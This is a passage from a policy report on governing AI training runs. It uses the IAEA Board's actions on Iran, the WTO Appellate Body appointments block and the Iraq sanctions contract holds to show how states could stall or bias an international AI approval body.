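| June 2026 | 21–3–10 | E3, US | China, Niger, Russia | Renewed demand, referral held back |
| 9 Sept 2026 | 23–3–8 | E3, US | China, Niger, Russia | Referral to the Security Council |

The Board also passed resolutions against Iran in 2009, 2011 and 2012, each with Russian and Chinese support. It normally meets in private, and most of the recent vote counts come from diplomats who spoke to reporters anonymously. The totals often fall short of the Board's 35 members because some are absent or have lost their vote. A state that owes the agency two years' contributions cannot normally vote, and Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that one member was in arrears that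 June. Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against 'flawed' IAEA resolution* identifies it as Venezuela, one of Iran's more reliable supporters. Iran probably lost a supporting vote as a result, but one vote would not have changed the outcome.

### Iran's case

Iran's first complaint is about who writes the resolutions. After the June 2025 vote, its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, called the text politically motivated and the Board "completely divided", according to Iran International's *Iran warns of strong reaction to IAEA rebuke, cites divided board* (2025). Iran Daily reports that a year later Iran's mission in Vienna called another resolution the product of a "shaky vote" and described the agency as "instrumentalized by warmongers". Najafi called the September 2026 referral a "political tool" that had destroyed confidence in the IAEA's impartiality, according to The Philadelphia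 Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*.

Russia and China accept much of this argument. In a joint statement with Iran in September 2026, they said the referral had no legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In a 2024 statement reproduced in the Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024), they and six other governments, including Iran's, accused the E3 of using "every single pretext" to interfere in matters that Iran and the secretariat could settle between themselves. They also objected that the E3 had acted less than a month after Iran's president and foreign minister died in a helicopter crash.

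The complaint about timing is stronger for November 2024. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, had just visited Iran and won an apparent concession on its most highly enriched uranium. A Board majority censured Iran the following week without waiting to see what his diplomacy produced. Iran responded by starting up more advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, as The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024) recounts. The resolution's sponsors answered that Iran had signed a series of similar promises since 2020 and kept none of them.

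Iran's most serious grievance concerns the attacks that followed the finding of 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined, striking nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. Iranian officials saw the vote as diplomatic cover for the attacks and complained that the agency had failed to condemn them or those of February 2026. The deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, argued in 2026 that Iran's enemies had bombed the sites, disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext for another resolution.

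The vote probably did not cause the attack, since a campaign of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare. Rumours of an imminent Israeli strike were already circulating when the Board met, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards*. The finding may still have made the attack easier to justify, although the IAEA's Statute, unlike the MIRI draft, gives no government a right to respond with force.

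**Leaks.** Iranian officials have also accused the IAEA of letting confidential information reach Israel. In June 2025 Iranian media said that documents obtained from Israel showed the agency had passed on the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. No independent investigation has confirmed this. Diplomats regularly leak the Board's draft resolutions and the results of closed votes to reporters. These leaks reveal little about nuclear sites, but they give a suspicious state some reason to doubt that its secrets are safe with the agency.

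### The sponsors' case

The sponsors begin with the man-made uranium particles that inspectors found at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, which Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. Like other states without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and let the agency check it. In June 2025 Grossi told the Board that Iran had repeatedly either not answered the agency's questions about these findings or not given technically credible answers. He added that Iran had tried to "sanitize" the locations, according to UN Geneva.

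Much of the suspicious activity took place before 2003, when Iran is thought to have stopped organised work on a nuclear weapon. The sponsors argued that the old traces still mattered because the agency did not know where the material had gone, and so could not be sure that Iran's current declarations were complete.

Inspectors had also been losing access since well before the bombing. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying an additional agreement that had given them wider access, and in September 2023 it barred several experienced inspectors. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Meanwhile Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent purity, close to the 90 per cent considered weapons grade. The agency put the stock at 440.9 kilograms. Ynetnews reports that Grossi warned this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but added that it did not mean Iran had one.

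Since the June 2025 strikes, Iran has let inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power plant but not into the bombed ones. Najafi says that military operations make safe access impossible. In November 2026 the E3 and the United States replied that Grossi saw no technical obstacle and had inspectors ready to go (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Gharibabadi's complaint about a manufactured pretext is partly persuasive for the bombed sites, but it does not account for the unexplained uranium or the barred inspectors, both of which predate the strikes.

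The sponsors can also point to a long sequence of warnings. The June 2025 resolution of the IAEA (2025) Board cites five earlier ones, starting in June 2020, that asked for much the same cooperation. The Board warned in June 2024 that it might order a full assessment, ordered one that November, and found Iran non-compliant in June 2025. At each of the 2024 votes, the sponsors said the Board could drop the matter once Grossi reported that Iran had resolved the outstanding questions. A state facing a purely political campaign would not normally have such a clear way to end it, although Iran could rely on this one only if it trusted the secretariat to report fairly.

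This sequence also shows how much a majority can do against one state even when the secretariat is honest. Without changing any findings, the sponsors could ask for a comprehensive report, set the deadline and decide when the report justified the next step. A majority on an AI approval body could likewise single out one country by asking for repeated assessments of its laboratories and not another country's, even if every assessment was accurate.

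### Did votes follow findings or alliances?

Between June 2022 and November 2024, the number of governors supporting action against Iran fell from 30 to 19, even though Iran's uranium stock grew and its cooperation got worse. The IAEA's findings alone therefore do not explain the change in votes. Part of the fall could be due to turnover, because about half of the elected seats change hands each year.

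The last three votes, in November 2025, in June 2026 and on 9 September 2026, are easier to compare because the same 35 states sat on the Board for all three. Its membership changes only after the annual General Conference. Support rose from 19 to 21 to 23, abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8, and the same three states voted no each time. A net four states moved from abstention to support while Iran kept refusing access to the bombed sites.

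During those same months, the United States and Israel fought a second war against Iran, which might have won Iran sympathy. The abstainers moved against Iran instead, which suggests that some of them were responding to its conduct. American pressure could have had the same effect, and it is hard to tell which mattered because the meetings were closed.

The votes of Russia and China fit the alliance explanation better. Both abstained on the finding of September 2005, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005), and both supported the referral five months later. Since June 2020 they have opposed every resolution. Undeclared nuclear work was at issue in both periods, and Iran's enrichment was far more advanced in the second. The politics had changed more than the evidence against Iran. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's nuclear programme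 in return for relief from sanctions, and Iran began to breach those limits only the following year. Russia and China could reasonably blame Washington for the crisis. Russia also came to rely on Iranian drones for its war in Ukraine, which gave it a more self-interested reason to help Iran.

The only other states to vote no since 2020 have been Burkina Faso and Niger. Military rulers in both countries had broken with France and turned to Russia for security, so their votes were probably not based on a close reading of the inspectors' reports.

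Western governments have also used their relationships with other states to influence votes. India, a leading non-aligned country, voted for the 2005 finding while it was negotiating a civil nuclear agreement with the United States. Before the 2006 referral, the American ambassador in Delhi said publicly that the agreement would probably fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India voted yes again, though it may have had its own reasons to oppose an Iranian bomb.

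Iran also lobbies. Before the November 2024 vote, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan to urge them to block the resolution, according to Iran International. An applicant to an AI approval body would probably have to lobby too. A small laboratory's government would have less to offer undecided states than Washington or Beijing, whatever the merits of the laboratory's application.

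### The milder treatment of South Korea

A fairer test is whether the Board would have treated an American ally the same way, and the closest case is South Korea's in 2004. That August, its government told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. The enriched uranium weighed only about 200 milligrams, but a small part of it was enriched to 77 per cent, higher than the 60 per cent that later caused so much alarm when Iran reached it. Inspectors also found that South Korean scientists had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s.

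The secretariat called South Korea's failure to report the work a matter of serious concern. In November 2004 the Board agreed, but it made no finding of non-compliance and did not refer the case to the Security Council. Its chair noted that the quantities were not significant and that South Korea had cooperated. Ten months later South Korea, then a member of the Board, voted to find Iran in non-compliance.

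There were good reasons to treat the two cases differently. Iran had hidden a much larger programme for about 18 years and was building plants that could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, whereas South Korea had run a few laboratory experiments. Inspectors could close the South Korean file because its government answered their questions, but twenty years later they were still waiting for Iran's answers about undeclared uranium.

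Yet both governments had broken the same basic duty to declare nuclear material and the work done with it. The Board neither found South Korea in non-compliance nor reported it to the Security Council. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's inspections department at the time, later argued that the Board should have found South Korea in non-compliance too. Such a finding need not have led to punishment. When Libya gave up its secret weapons programme, the Board found it in non-compliance in March 2004 but praised its cooperation and reported it to the Security Council for information only.

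Libya's treatment counts somewhat in the sponsors' favour, because it had poor relations with the United States and still benefited from admitting its violations. Romania had a similar experience in 1992, after its new government disclosed a plutonium experiment from the communist period. The Board has found four other states in non-compliance: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. All four were adversaries of the United States at the time, and all four had serious undeclared nuclear activities. With so few cases, no one can cleanly separate the effect of being an American adversary from the effect of breaking the rules on a large scale.

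The comparison suggests that alliances influence what the Board calls a breach more than whether inspectors find one. An AI approval body would face a similar choice whenever an application fell slightly short of the standard. It could ask a friendly government to correct its application but refuse a rival's outright.

### Is the secretariat biased?

Iran makes the same charge against the IAEA's staff. Gulf News reported that two days before the September 2026 referral, Iran's mission in Vienna told the agency to stop "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced reporting". There appears to be no systematic study of bias in the staff's reports or the Board's votes. Such a study would be hard to do well because contested votes are rare and mostly concern Iran, and much of the inspectors' evidence is secret.

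The best-known evidence of partiality concerns Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat who became Director General in December 2009. American diplomats reported that autumn, in a cable WikiLeaks later published, that he had said he was firmly on Washington's side on key strategic decisions, including Iran. He may have been telling an important member what it wanted to hear. His predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, had annoyed the United States by disputing its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion. The secretariat's independence has therefore varied with its leader, and governments know this when they vote on a new one.

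Rivals can also influence where inspectors look. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified the Turquzabad site as a secret nuclear warehouse, and inspectors took samples there in early 2019. Israel had an obvious interest in the result, but the samples contained uranium that Iran could not explain to the agency's satisfaction. A finding can be accurate even when a rival supplied the tip, but inspectors who receive most of their tips from one side will find more violations by the other.

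Uranium particles are unusually good evidence because several laboratories can measure the same sample. Judging whether a proposed training run would produce a dangerous model depends much more on interpretation. A biased secretariat could therefore favour one applicant over another more easily in an AI approval process than at the IAEA, and outsiders would find the bias harder to prove.

### What the Board cannot do

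The Board has voted against Iran, but it has never had the power that an AI approval body would have. It judges whether states have complied with agreements and cannot license a national nuclear programme or order one to close. The Statute's closest equivalent to a licence applies to projects that receive the agency's help, or to arrangements where the parties ask it to apply nuclear safeguards. In these cases the IAEA may examine and approve the design of a reactor or other equipment, but it may judge the design only on military use, health and safety, and whether inspectors could do their work. The MIRI draft does not limit its inspectors to a set list of grounds.

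Iran did not need the Board's permission to continue, and it often expanded its programme in response to a vote. In November 2022 it began enriching to 60 per cent at Fordow, a site deep under a mountain. It announced a new enrichment plant after the June 2025 finding. After the November 2025 resolution it formally ended an agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections, though Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, notes that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out. The resolutions did not stop the enrichment plants, which ran until they were bombed.

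Under an approval process, delay would hurt the state seeking approval instead of its opponents. Iran's opponents had to assemble a majority before the Board could act, and Iran could keep enriching uranium while they tried. Seven years of argument over uranium traces did Iran a good deal of diplomatic harm, but a similar argument over an application would have kept a training run from starting.

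The Board's strongest step is to refer a case to the Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes. In 2006 they allowed the Council to order Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with inspectors, and then to impose sanctions when Iran refused. By 2026 they no longer supported such measures. The day after the September referral, they opposed an attempt to revive the Council's sanctions committee on Iran (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). They then vetoed an American-backed resolution on a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

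The Council discussed the referral on 27 October. Grossi asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because of the expected vetoes. Russia denied that the meeting was lawful, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. Three weeks later, Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in Iran during the previous quarter had been at Bushehr.

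Vetoes have not protected Iran completely. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended earlier UN sanctions, but they would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Western members could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote. The sanctions returned in September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China maintain that the whole arrangement expired that October.

Russia and China can therefore lose vote after vote on the Board and still prevent most of the consequences at the Security Council. China has also used the Board itself to challenge Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. If an AI approval body's refusals took effect immediately, an outvoted great power would have no Security Council veto to fall back on. But if refusals needed the Security Council's consent, each of the five permanent members could block the refusal of its own training runs and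 those of its friends, however dangerous they were.

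## One state blocking appointments: the WTO Appellate Body

At the IAEA, Iran has repeatedly lost votes to a majority, but at the WTO a single member has blocked the majority. The United States has stopped about four-fifths of the membership from filling the seats on the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, by withholding its agreement whenever a seat fell vacant. It did not need to change a treaty or leave the organisation to do this.

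### How the WTO settles a dispute

A government that thinks another has broken trade rules must first ask for consultations. If these fail, usually after 60 days, it can ask for a panel, normally three trade specialists who are not citizens of either country. The panel examines the facts and the law and writes a report. Either side may appeal, but only on points of law. Three of the seven Appellate Body members hear the appeal and can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal findings. A government that loses must change its policy within a reasonable time. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs.

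All WTO members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which makes the formal decisions. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* requires it to decide by consensus, meaning that no member present formally objects. Before 1995, under the GATT, an earlier trade agreement, a government could use the consensus rule to block a ruling against itself. To prevent this, the negotiators who created the WTO reversed the rule for the most important steps, so a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

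| Step | What happens if members disagree | Can one state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | The panel goes ahead at the second request | Only once |
| Choosing the panellists | After 20 days, either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose | No |
| Adopting a panel report | Adoption is automatic unless a party appeals | Only a party to the case, by appealing |
| Appointing Appellate Body members | The seat stays empty | Yes |
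| Adopting an Appellate Body report | Adoption is automatic | No |

On 24 November 2026, the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American tariffs. If Brazil asks again, the United States alone cannot prevent the panel.

Appointments to the Appellate Body stayed under the ordinary consensus rule. The Understanding requires that "vacancies shall be filled as they arise", but it provides no vote or other means of filling them when members disagree. The negotiators may have thought that the duty to fill vacancies was enough. Members cannot easily correct the omission now because amending the Understanding also requires consensus, which the United States could block.

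### How the Appellate Body ran out of members

Appellate Body members serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. In May 2016 the Obama administration refused to support a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean trade lawyer. Its officials objected that several rulings he had helped write went beyond what was needed to settle the disputes. Three members decide each case and their individual opinions are anonymous, so outsiders could not tell how far Chang was responsible for them. The other six members warned that tying reappointment to particular rulings would damage trust in their independence.

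WTO members filled Chang's seat later that year with another South Korean, Hyun Chong Kim, and the court kept working. Vacancies began to accumulate in 2017, under the first Trump administration. Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández of Mexico finished his second term in June, Kim resigned in August to become South Korea's trade minister, and Peter Van den Bossche of Belgium left in December. The United States blocked the selection of replacements. In 2018 it also refused a second term to Shree Servansing of Mauritius, which left three members, the minimum needed to hear a case.

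The terms of Thomas Graham of the United States and Ujal Singh Bhatia of India ended on 10 December 2019. This left the Appellate Body with one member, Hong Zhao of China, down from seven about two and a half years earlier. Her term expired in November 2020. Other governments could see from the term dates when membership would fall below three, but they had no procedure to prevent it.

The Biden administration did not lift the block. Howse writes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the administration wanted members to reconsider the whole question of appeals as part of broader reform talks. American opposition has therefore lasted through presidents of both parties, so it is hard to attribute to one leader's dislike of international bodies.

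### The American case

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which conducts American trade policy, gave the fullest account of its objections in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (February 2020). USTR mainly accuses the court of overreaching by adding obligations that governments had never agreed to. According to USTR, the court reviewed questions of fact, gave opinions on points that did not need deciding, and told panels to follow its earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to, a test found in no WTO agreement.

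Some of these rulings weakened American defences against imports. The court effectively banned "zeroing", a way of calculating how far below its normal price a foreign company is selling. Officials who use it count sales below that price but give no credit for sales above it, which tends to raise tariffs. The court also narrowed the definition of a "public body", so that government ownership alone was not enough to treat a state-owned company's support for other firms as a subsidy. USTR argued that this favoured China and other economies with large state sectors.

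The United States' procedural complaints are easier to check. The Understanding provides that an appeal may "in no case" exceed 90 days, but from 2011 the Appellate Body routinely took longer, sometimes over a year. It also let members whose terms had ended finish their cases under Rule 15 of its working procedures. Some members kept working for more than a year, and USTR saw a conflict of interest because they were paid for as long as a case lasted.

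The United States is right about the deadline, since the text allows no exceptions. Its block on appointments later made delays worse by leaving fewer people to hear cases, but the delays had begun years earlier. Its position on Rule 15 is weaker, because the rule dated from the court's early years and was meant to avoid the further delay that replacing a judge halfway through a case would usually cause. Whether the court overreached is harder to settle. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* notes that the court's defenders point to a lack of resources and to vague agreements that needed interpretation.

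USTR also pointed out that members had filed 155 disputes against the United States, more than a quarter of the total, while no other member had faced a hundred. It cited analyses in which up to about 90 per cent of the cases pursued against the United States ended with a finding against it. These figures are weak evidence of bias, because complainants win most WTO cases whoever the defendant is. Governments seldom pursue cases they expect to lose, and the United States has also been a frequent and successful complainant.

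These legal arguments reflect a broader objection to outside authority. USTR wrote in 2020 that it would not be legitimate to submit to a rule imposed by "three individuals sitting in Geneva" without the agreement of the United States or its Congress. The *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) repeat that limits on the court are vital to American sovereignty. They add that before talks could be productive, members would need to consider whether a reformed system was possible at all.

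A government that blocks appointments does not have to say what would make it stop. USTR wrote its 2020 report to explain the problem and "not dictate solutions", and an American paper on reform in July 2023 contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026). Other members could not end the block by meeting American demands, because they did not know which changes would be enough.

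### The reply of the 130 members

At almost every regular meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body, a large group of members proposes to start selecting judges, and the United States objects. It objected for the 90th time in September 2025 and the 98th on 23 June 2026. The proposal came up for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, when Colombia introduced it on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members, two more than in June. More than 25 members spoke in support, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

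The group's legal argument is that members have a duty to fill vacancies as they arise, and that talks about reforming the court do not suspend that duty. In February Colombia added that members "did not and do not consent" to the erosion of the system, as reported in *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). This argument does not require the group to agree on whether the court overreached, and some of its members have criticised particular rulings.

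The United States opposes letting the Appellate Body work normally while talks continue. *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in May the United States called the proposal a "non-reform agenda item". In November it recalled 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019 that it had identified at the October meeting. The disagreement is partly about bargaining power, because the United States would lose its main means of forcing changes if members filled the seats first. It has little need to compromise while the seats stay empty.

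The talks have produced little. In June 2022 ministers set 2024 as the deadline for a fully working system. Marco Molina, Guatemala's deputy ambassador, led informal negotiations and produced a draft text in February 2024, but his government reportedly dismissed him within a week and his talks ended. Usha Dwarka-Canabady of Mauritius took over in May. She made some progress, but members missed the deadline, and no further progress had been reported by September 2026. Positions had reportedly converged only on easier access to the system for developing countries, and some differences remained there too.

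A ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 failed to produce a meaningful outcome on WTO reform. Brazil's ambassador, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, restarted the talks on dispute settlement in June. According to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026), members had agreed by September that they needed to relearn the system's history and what earlier negotiators had discussed. They have since held information sessions, including one in October on alternatives to litigation and on making panel reports final. If panel reports were final, there would be no appeals and therefore no need to fill the missing judges' seats.

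Even the record of these sessions was disputed. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) recounts that on 27 October the United States thanked the chair for summarising an informal meeting but cautioned against any future report that tried to summarise members' views. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

### An appeal "into the void"

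The missing judges matter because an appeal stops a panel's ruling from taking effect. Once a party appeals, the Dispute Settlement Body cannot consider the panel's report until the appeal is complete, and with nobody to hear it, the appeal never ends. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void."

The Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in 2022, gave tax credits to renewable energy projects and a bonus to those that used American materials. To earn the bonus, a project had to use only American structural steel and iron. The required American share of manufactured components started at 40 per cent and was due to rise to 55 per cent for most projects. China complained to the WTO in March 2024 that the bonus discriminated against imports.

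The panel's members came from Botswana, Canada and Kenya. The United States did not contest that the bonuses broke the rules China cited, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. It relied only on an exception for measures that protect public morals, arguing that China's economic practices were unfair. The panel found that American officials and senators had promoted the act for economic reasons such as energy security and domestic manufacturing, not moral ones. It also noted that the steel rule shut out friendly countries as well as China, and that projects using foreign steel still received the basic credit.

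On 30 January 2026 the panel ruled for China. It recommended that the United States withdraw the bonuses by 1 October (Reuters, *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*, 2026). Under the normal procedure, the Dispute Settlement Body would have adopted the report within 60 days unless a party appealed. If the Appellate Body had been working and had met its deadline, an appeal would have delayed the outcome by about three months.

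In late February, the United States appealed the panel report in China's dispute over clean energy subsidies, and the chair removed the report from the agenda of the 24 February meeting. At that meeting, the United States blocked the appointment of Appellate Body judges for the 95th time. China said it was disappointed by an appeal to a body that could not function. The American representative answered that the panel had taken "flawed legal shortcuts" and ignored China's own policies, according to AFP's *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies*.

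Because members never adopted the report, the October date had no legal force. The United States had no binding duty to withdraw the bonuses, and China could not get WTO permission to retaliate. In practice the appeal let the United States block the ruling, as losing governments could before 1995. Naidu argues that a government able to do this has less need of a good legal defence. She also quotes the American trade scholar Todd Tucker, whose explanation could also be true. He thinks the Trump administration chose a weak defence because it did not want to argue for Biden's climate policies.

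Other governments have also kept rulings from taking effect by appealing to the disabled Appellate Body. Indonesia did this after losing a case that the European Union had brought over Indonesian restrictions on raw materials. In November 2025 both the EU and Indonesia appealed a panel report on European steel duties. The EU did so even though it supports the proposal to fill the body's vacant seats, and it blamed Indonesia for refusing repeated offers of arbitration.

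The possibility of such an appeal also affects cases where nobody has appealed. In April 2023 a panel ruled for Taiwan in a dispute over Indian tariffs on technology products. The two sides have since repeatedly asked the Dispute Settlement Body to postpone considering the report while they negotiate. Taiwan may reasonably prefer an unfinished case to an appeal that would leave it without a binding ruling, but India can negotiate knowing that it can still appeal.

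Howse is less pessimistic about the block, which stopped the Appellate Body from issuing new rulings. He wrote in 2023 that panels were still following its earlier rulings, including some that the United States had hoped to escape, and that members were still bringing a steady stream of cases. Most trade also continued under WTO rules.

### The substitute court

In 2020 the EU and a group of other members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It uses an article of the Understanding that lets two governments settle a dispute by arbitration. Participants promise to take any appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear them. The United States could not veto the arrangement because it rests on an existing article and binds only those who join.

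Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova joined in March 2026. That brought the number of participants to 34, counting the EU as one, according to the list in Kanth (2026), *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage*. They include China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Canada and Australia. The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Russia are not on the list.

Governments have rarely used the MPIA. By 2023 its arbitrators had decided one appeal, between the EU and Colombia over duties on frozen chips. They issued another award in July 2025, in a case the EU had brought against China over patents. The EU and Türkiye agreed to arbitrate an appeal over medicines without using the MPIA. The MPIA also affects disputes that are never appealed, since a government that knows it cannot escape a ruling may settle or accept the panel's report.

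In the Colombian case the arbitrators applied a provision that the Appellate Body had largely ignored, giving national authorities more room to make their own judgements on unfairly cheap imports. Howse notes that this partly met an American complaint, but the United States has not joined the arrangement. Because it is so often the defendant, it has an obvious reason to stay out. If it joined, it could enforce rulings against other participants but could no longer avoid rulings against itself.

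### Appointments as a hidden veto

If all members must agree on who fills a post, any one of them can keep it empty and so block the work that only the post-holder can do. Suppose seven experts on an AI approval body decided on training runs by majority vote, and no government could veto or overrule their decisions. If governments chose the experts by consensus and at least three experts had to hear each application, one government could still stop the body from hearing applications by rejecting every candidate as the experts' terms ended. It would never have to object to a particular run or give a reason that anyone could test.

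The same power could influence experts still in office. After the United States objected to Chang's rulings, other judges who hoped for a second term had reason to consider how it would react to theirs. An AI expert nearing reappointment might likewise hesitate to approve a Chinese run or refuse an American one, and this pressure would be harder to detect than a vacancy.

The effect of blocking appointments depends on what happens while no decision can be made. At the WTO, the disputed policy stays in place, which favours the defendant, and the United States has been the defendant more often than any other member. Under an AI approval process, training runs could not start without a decision, so blocking appointments would stop every state's runs, including those of the state responsible, unless the rules approved runs automatically when no decision was made. Like blocking the budget, the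 tactic would suit a state with few runs awaiting approval, perhaps because it had just finished a large one.

An appeals tribunal for refused applications would create a different problem, because every refusal would stand if the tribunal had no members. A rival that had influenced a refusal could then protect it by blocking appointments, as a losing government at the WTO protects its policy by appealing.

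Other states would also find it harder to build a substitute for an AI approval body than for the Appellate Body. The MPIA is useful without the United States because a trade dispute usually concerns two governments, and both can agree to arbitration, but a dangerous AI model could harm countries that had no part in training it. If the United States or China stayed outside a substitute approval body, it would have no authority over many of the largest training runs.

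The United States is blocking appointments at the WTO, yet its officials also warn that international institutions could hold back American AI. Its complaint about the Appellate Body, that the judges enlarged the limited role it had accepted for them, resembles Kratsios's warning about "drift". WTO members can overrule the Appellate Body's reading of an agreement only by a three-quarters majority, whereas the United States could stop appointments alone.

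The judges the United States objected to were not agents of a rival government, and the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding requires them to be independent of all governments, although USTR thought some of their rulings helped China. Keeping Chinese officials away from American applications would therefore address only part of the US concern. The United States would still worry about independent experts interpreting their powers too broadly, and a narrow list of grounds for refusal would address that more directly.

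China won the tax credit case before the panel but could not enforce the ruling, because the United States, which had lost, was also blocking appointments to the Appellate Body. China would have good reason to refuse to join any AI body whose appointments the United States could block, while the United States would probably want a say over appointments before it agreed to join.

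## Delay without refusal: Iraq sanctions contracts, AUKUS submarines and the cost of lost months

When the United States blocks appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, it has to object at nearly every meeting, and other members criticise it on the record. A government that only asks for more time on one application attracts far less attention. For years, members of the UN Security Council could place such holds on Iraq's purchases of civilian goods. Iraq is probably the best-documented case of states using holds against a country they distrusted. UN records show how many purchases they held up, what these were worth, and how weapons experts later assessed the goods.

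### The committee on Iraq sanctions

The Security Council banned most trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Resolution 661 created a committee of all 15 Council members to run the sanctions. The oil-for-food programme, which the Council authorised in 1995, let Iraq sell oil while the UN controlled the proceeds and spent most of them on food, medicine and other civilian needs.

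A supplier's government sent each contract to the UN's Office of the Iraq Programme, which circulated it to the committee, and the contract went ahead if no member objected. A member that was not ready to agree could place a hold on it, which the other members could not vote to lift. According to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002), any Council member could delay a contract indefinitely. From March 2000, some basic goods could skip the committee, but most industrial equipment still had to go through it.

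The backlog grew quickly. In February 2001 the UN office put it at over $3.18 billion, according to a message in the archive of the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, a British group. That was 16.6 per cent of all contracts circulated, up from 10.6 per cent the previous July. The UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003) records that by late June 2002 members had holds on 2,202 applications worth over $5.4 billion. That was probably close to the peak, because new rules took effect on 1 July. The applications on hold in late June were worth more than a fifth of everything the programme had delivered by that autumn.

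Members usually said that a contract lacked technical specifications or that the goods could have military as well as civilian uses. UN News' *Iraq*, a May 2001 report, describes a week in which the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and placed holds on another 24 worth $238.4 million. One electricity contract worth $147 million accounted for most of the sharp increase in the value of contracts on hold. The newly held goods also included diesel locomotives.

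A government could give either reason honestly. Iraq had run secret weapons programmes, and after UN weapons inspectors left in December 1998 it was harder to check what happened to a pump or a lorry once it arrived. But a government that only wanted to delay could give the same reasons, since most industrial equipment has some military use and a reviewer can always ask for another specification.

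### Who placed the holds, and why

The United States placed the great majority of the holds and Britain most of the rest. Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, blamed both countries, according to Dawn's *Iraq accuses US UK of blocking contracts*. In *Invisible War* (2010), a history of the sanctions, the philosopher Joy Gordon argued that American officials interpreted "dual use" far more broadly than any realistic threat justified. In one of her examples, the United States held up childhood vaccines in 2001 on the grounds that Iraq might grow weapons from the weakened cultures in them. It lifted the holds soon after newspapers reported them, which suggests that the delay was easy to maintain only while the United States did not have to defend it in public.

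American officials also released holds at convenient moments. In 2001 the United States and Britain were seeking support for sanctions reform. Russia opposed a one-month extension meant to keep up the pressure for a deal, then accepted it when the United States released $700 million worth of contracts, many of them Russian. Near the end of that month, the United States released $80 million worth of Chinese contracts, including mobile telephone equipment from Huawei, which the Pentagon had earlier accused of helping Iraq improve its air defences. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq's *Iraq sanctions reform* (2002) collects these episodes from press reports.

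The reform failed that summer anyway. In March 2002 American and Russian negotiators agreed on a list of controlled goods, and a Russian official said the agreement freed another $740 million in Russian contracts. His American counterpart, John Wolf, said the freeze had been "apolitical and necessary to prevent any military exports". A diplomatic source told the *Financial Times* that the deal was the boldest American attempt yet to use holds to win political agreement.

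Wolf's explanation is possible. Russian company officials had visited Washington to talk to American technical experts, and better information is a good reason to lift a hold. But the explanation is less convincing for three large releases that each coincided with a negotiation, because Russia's position on an extension would not have made dangerous goods safer.

Members were less strict about other weaknesses in the sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* notes that later investigations questioned why committee members, including the United States, had done so little to stop Iraq's profitable oil sales outside the programme. While the committee argued over locomotives, those sales gave Iraq money that the UN did not control.

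### What changed in 2002

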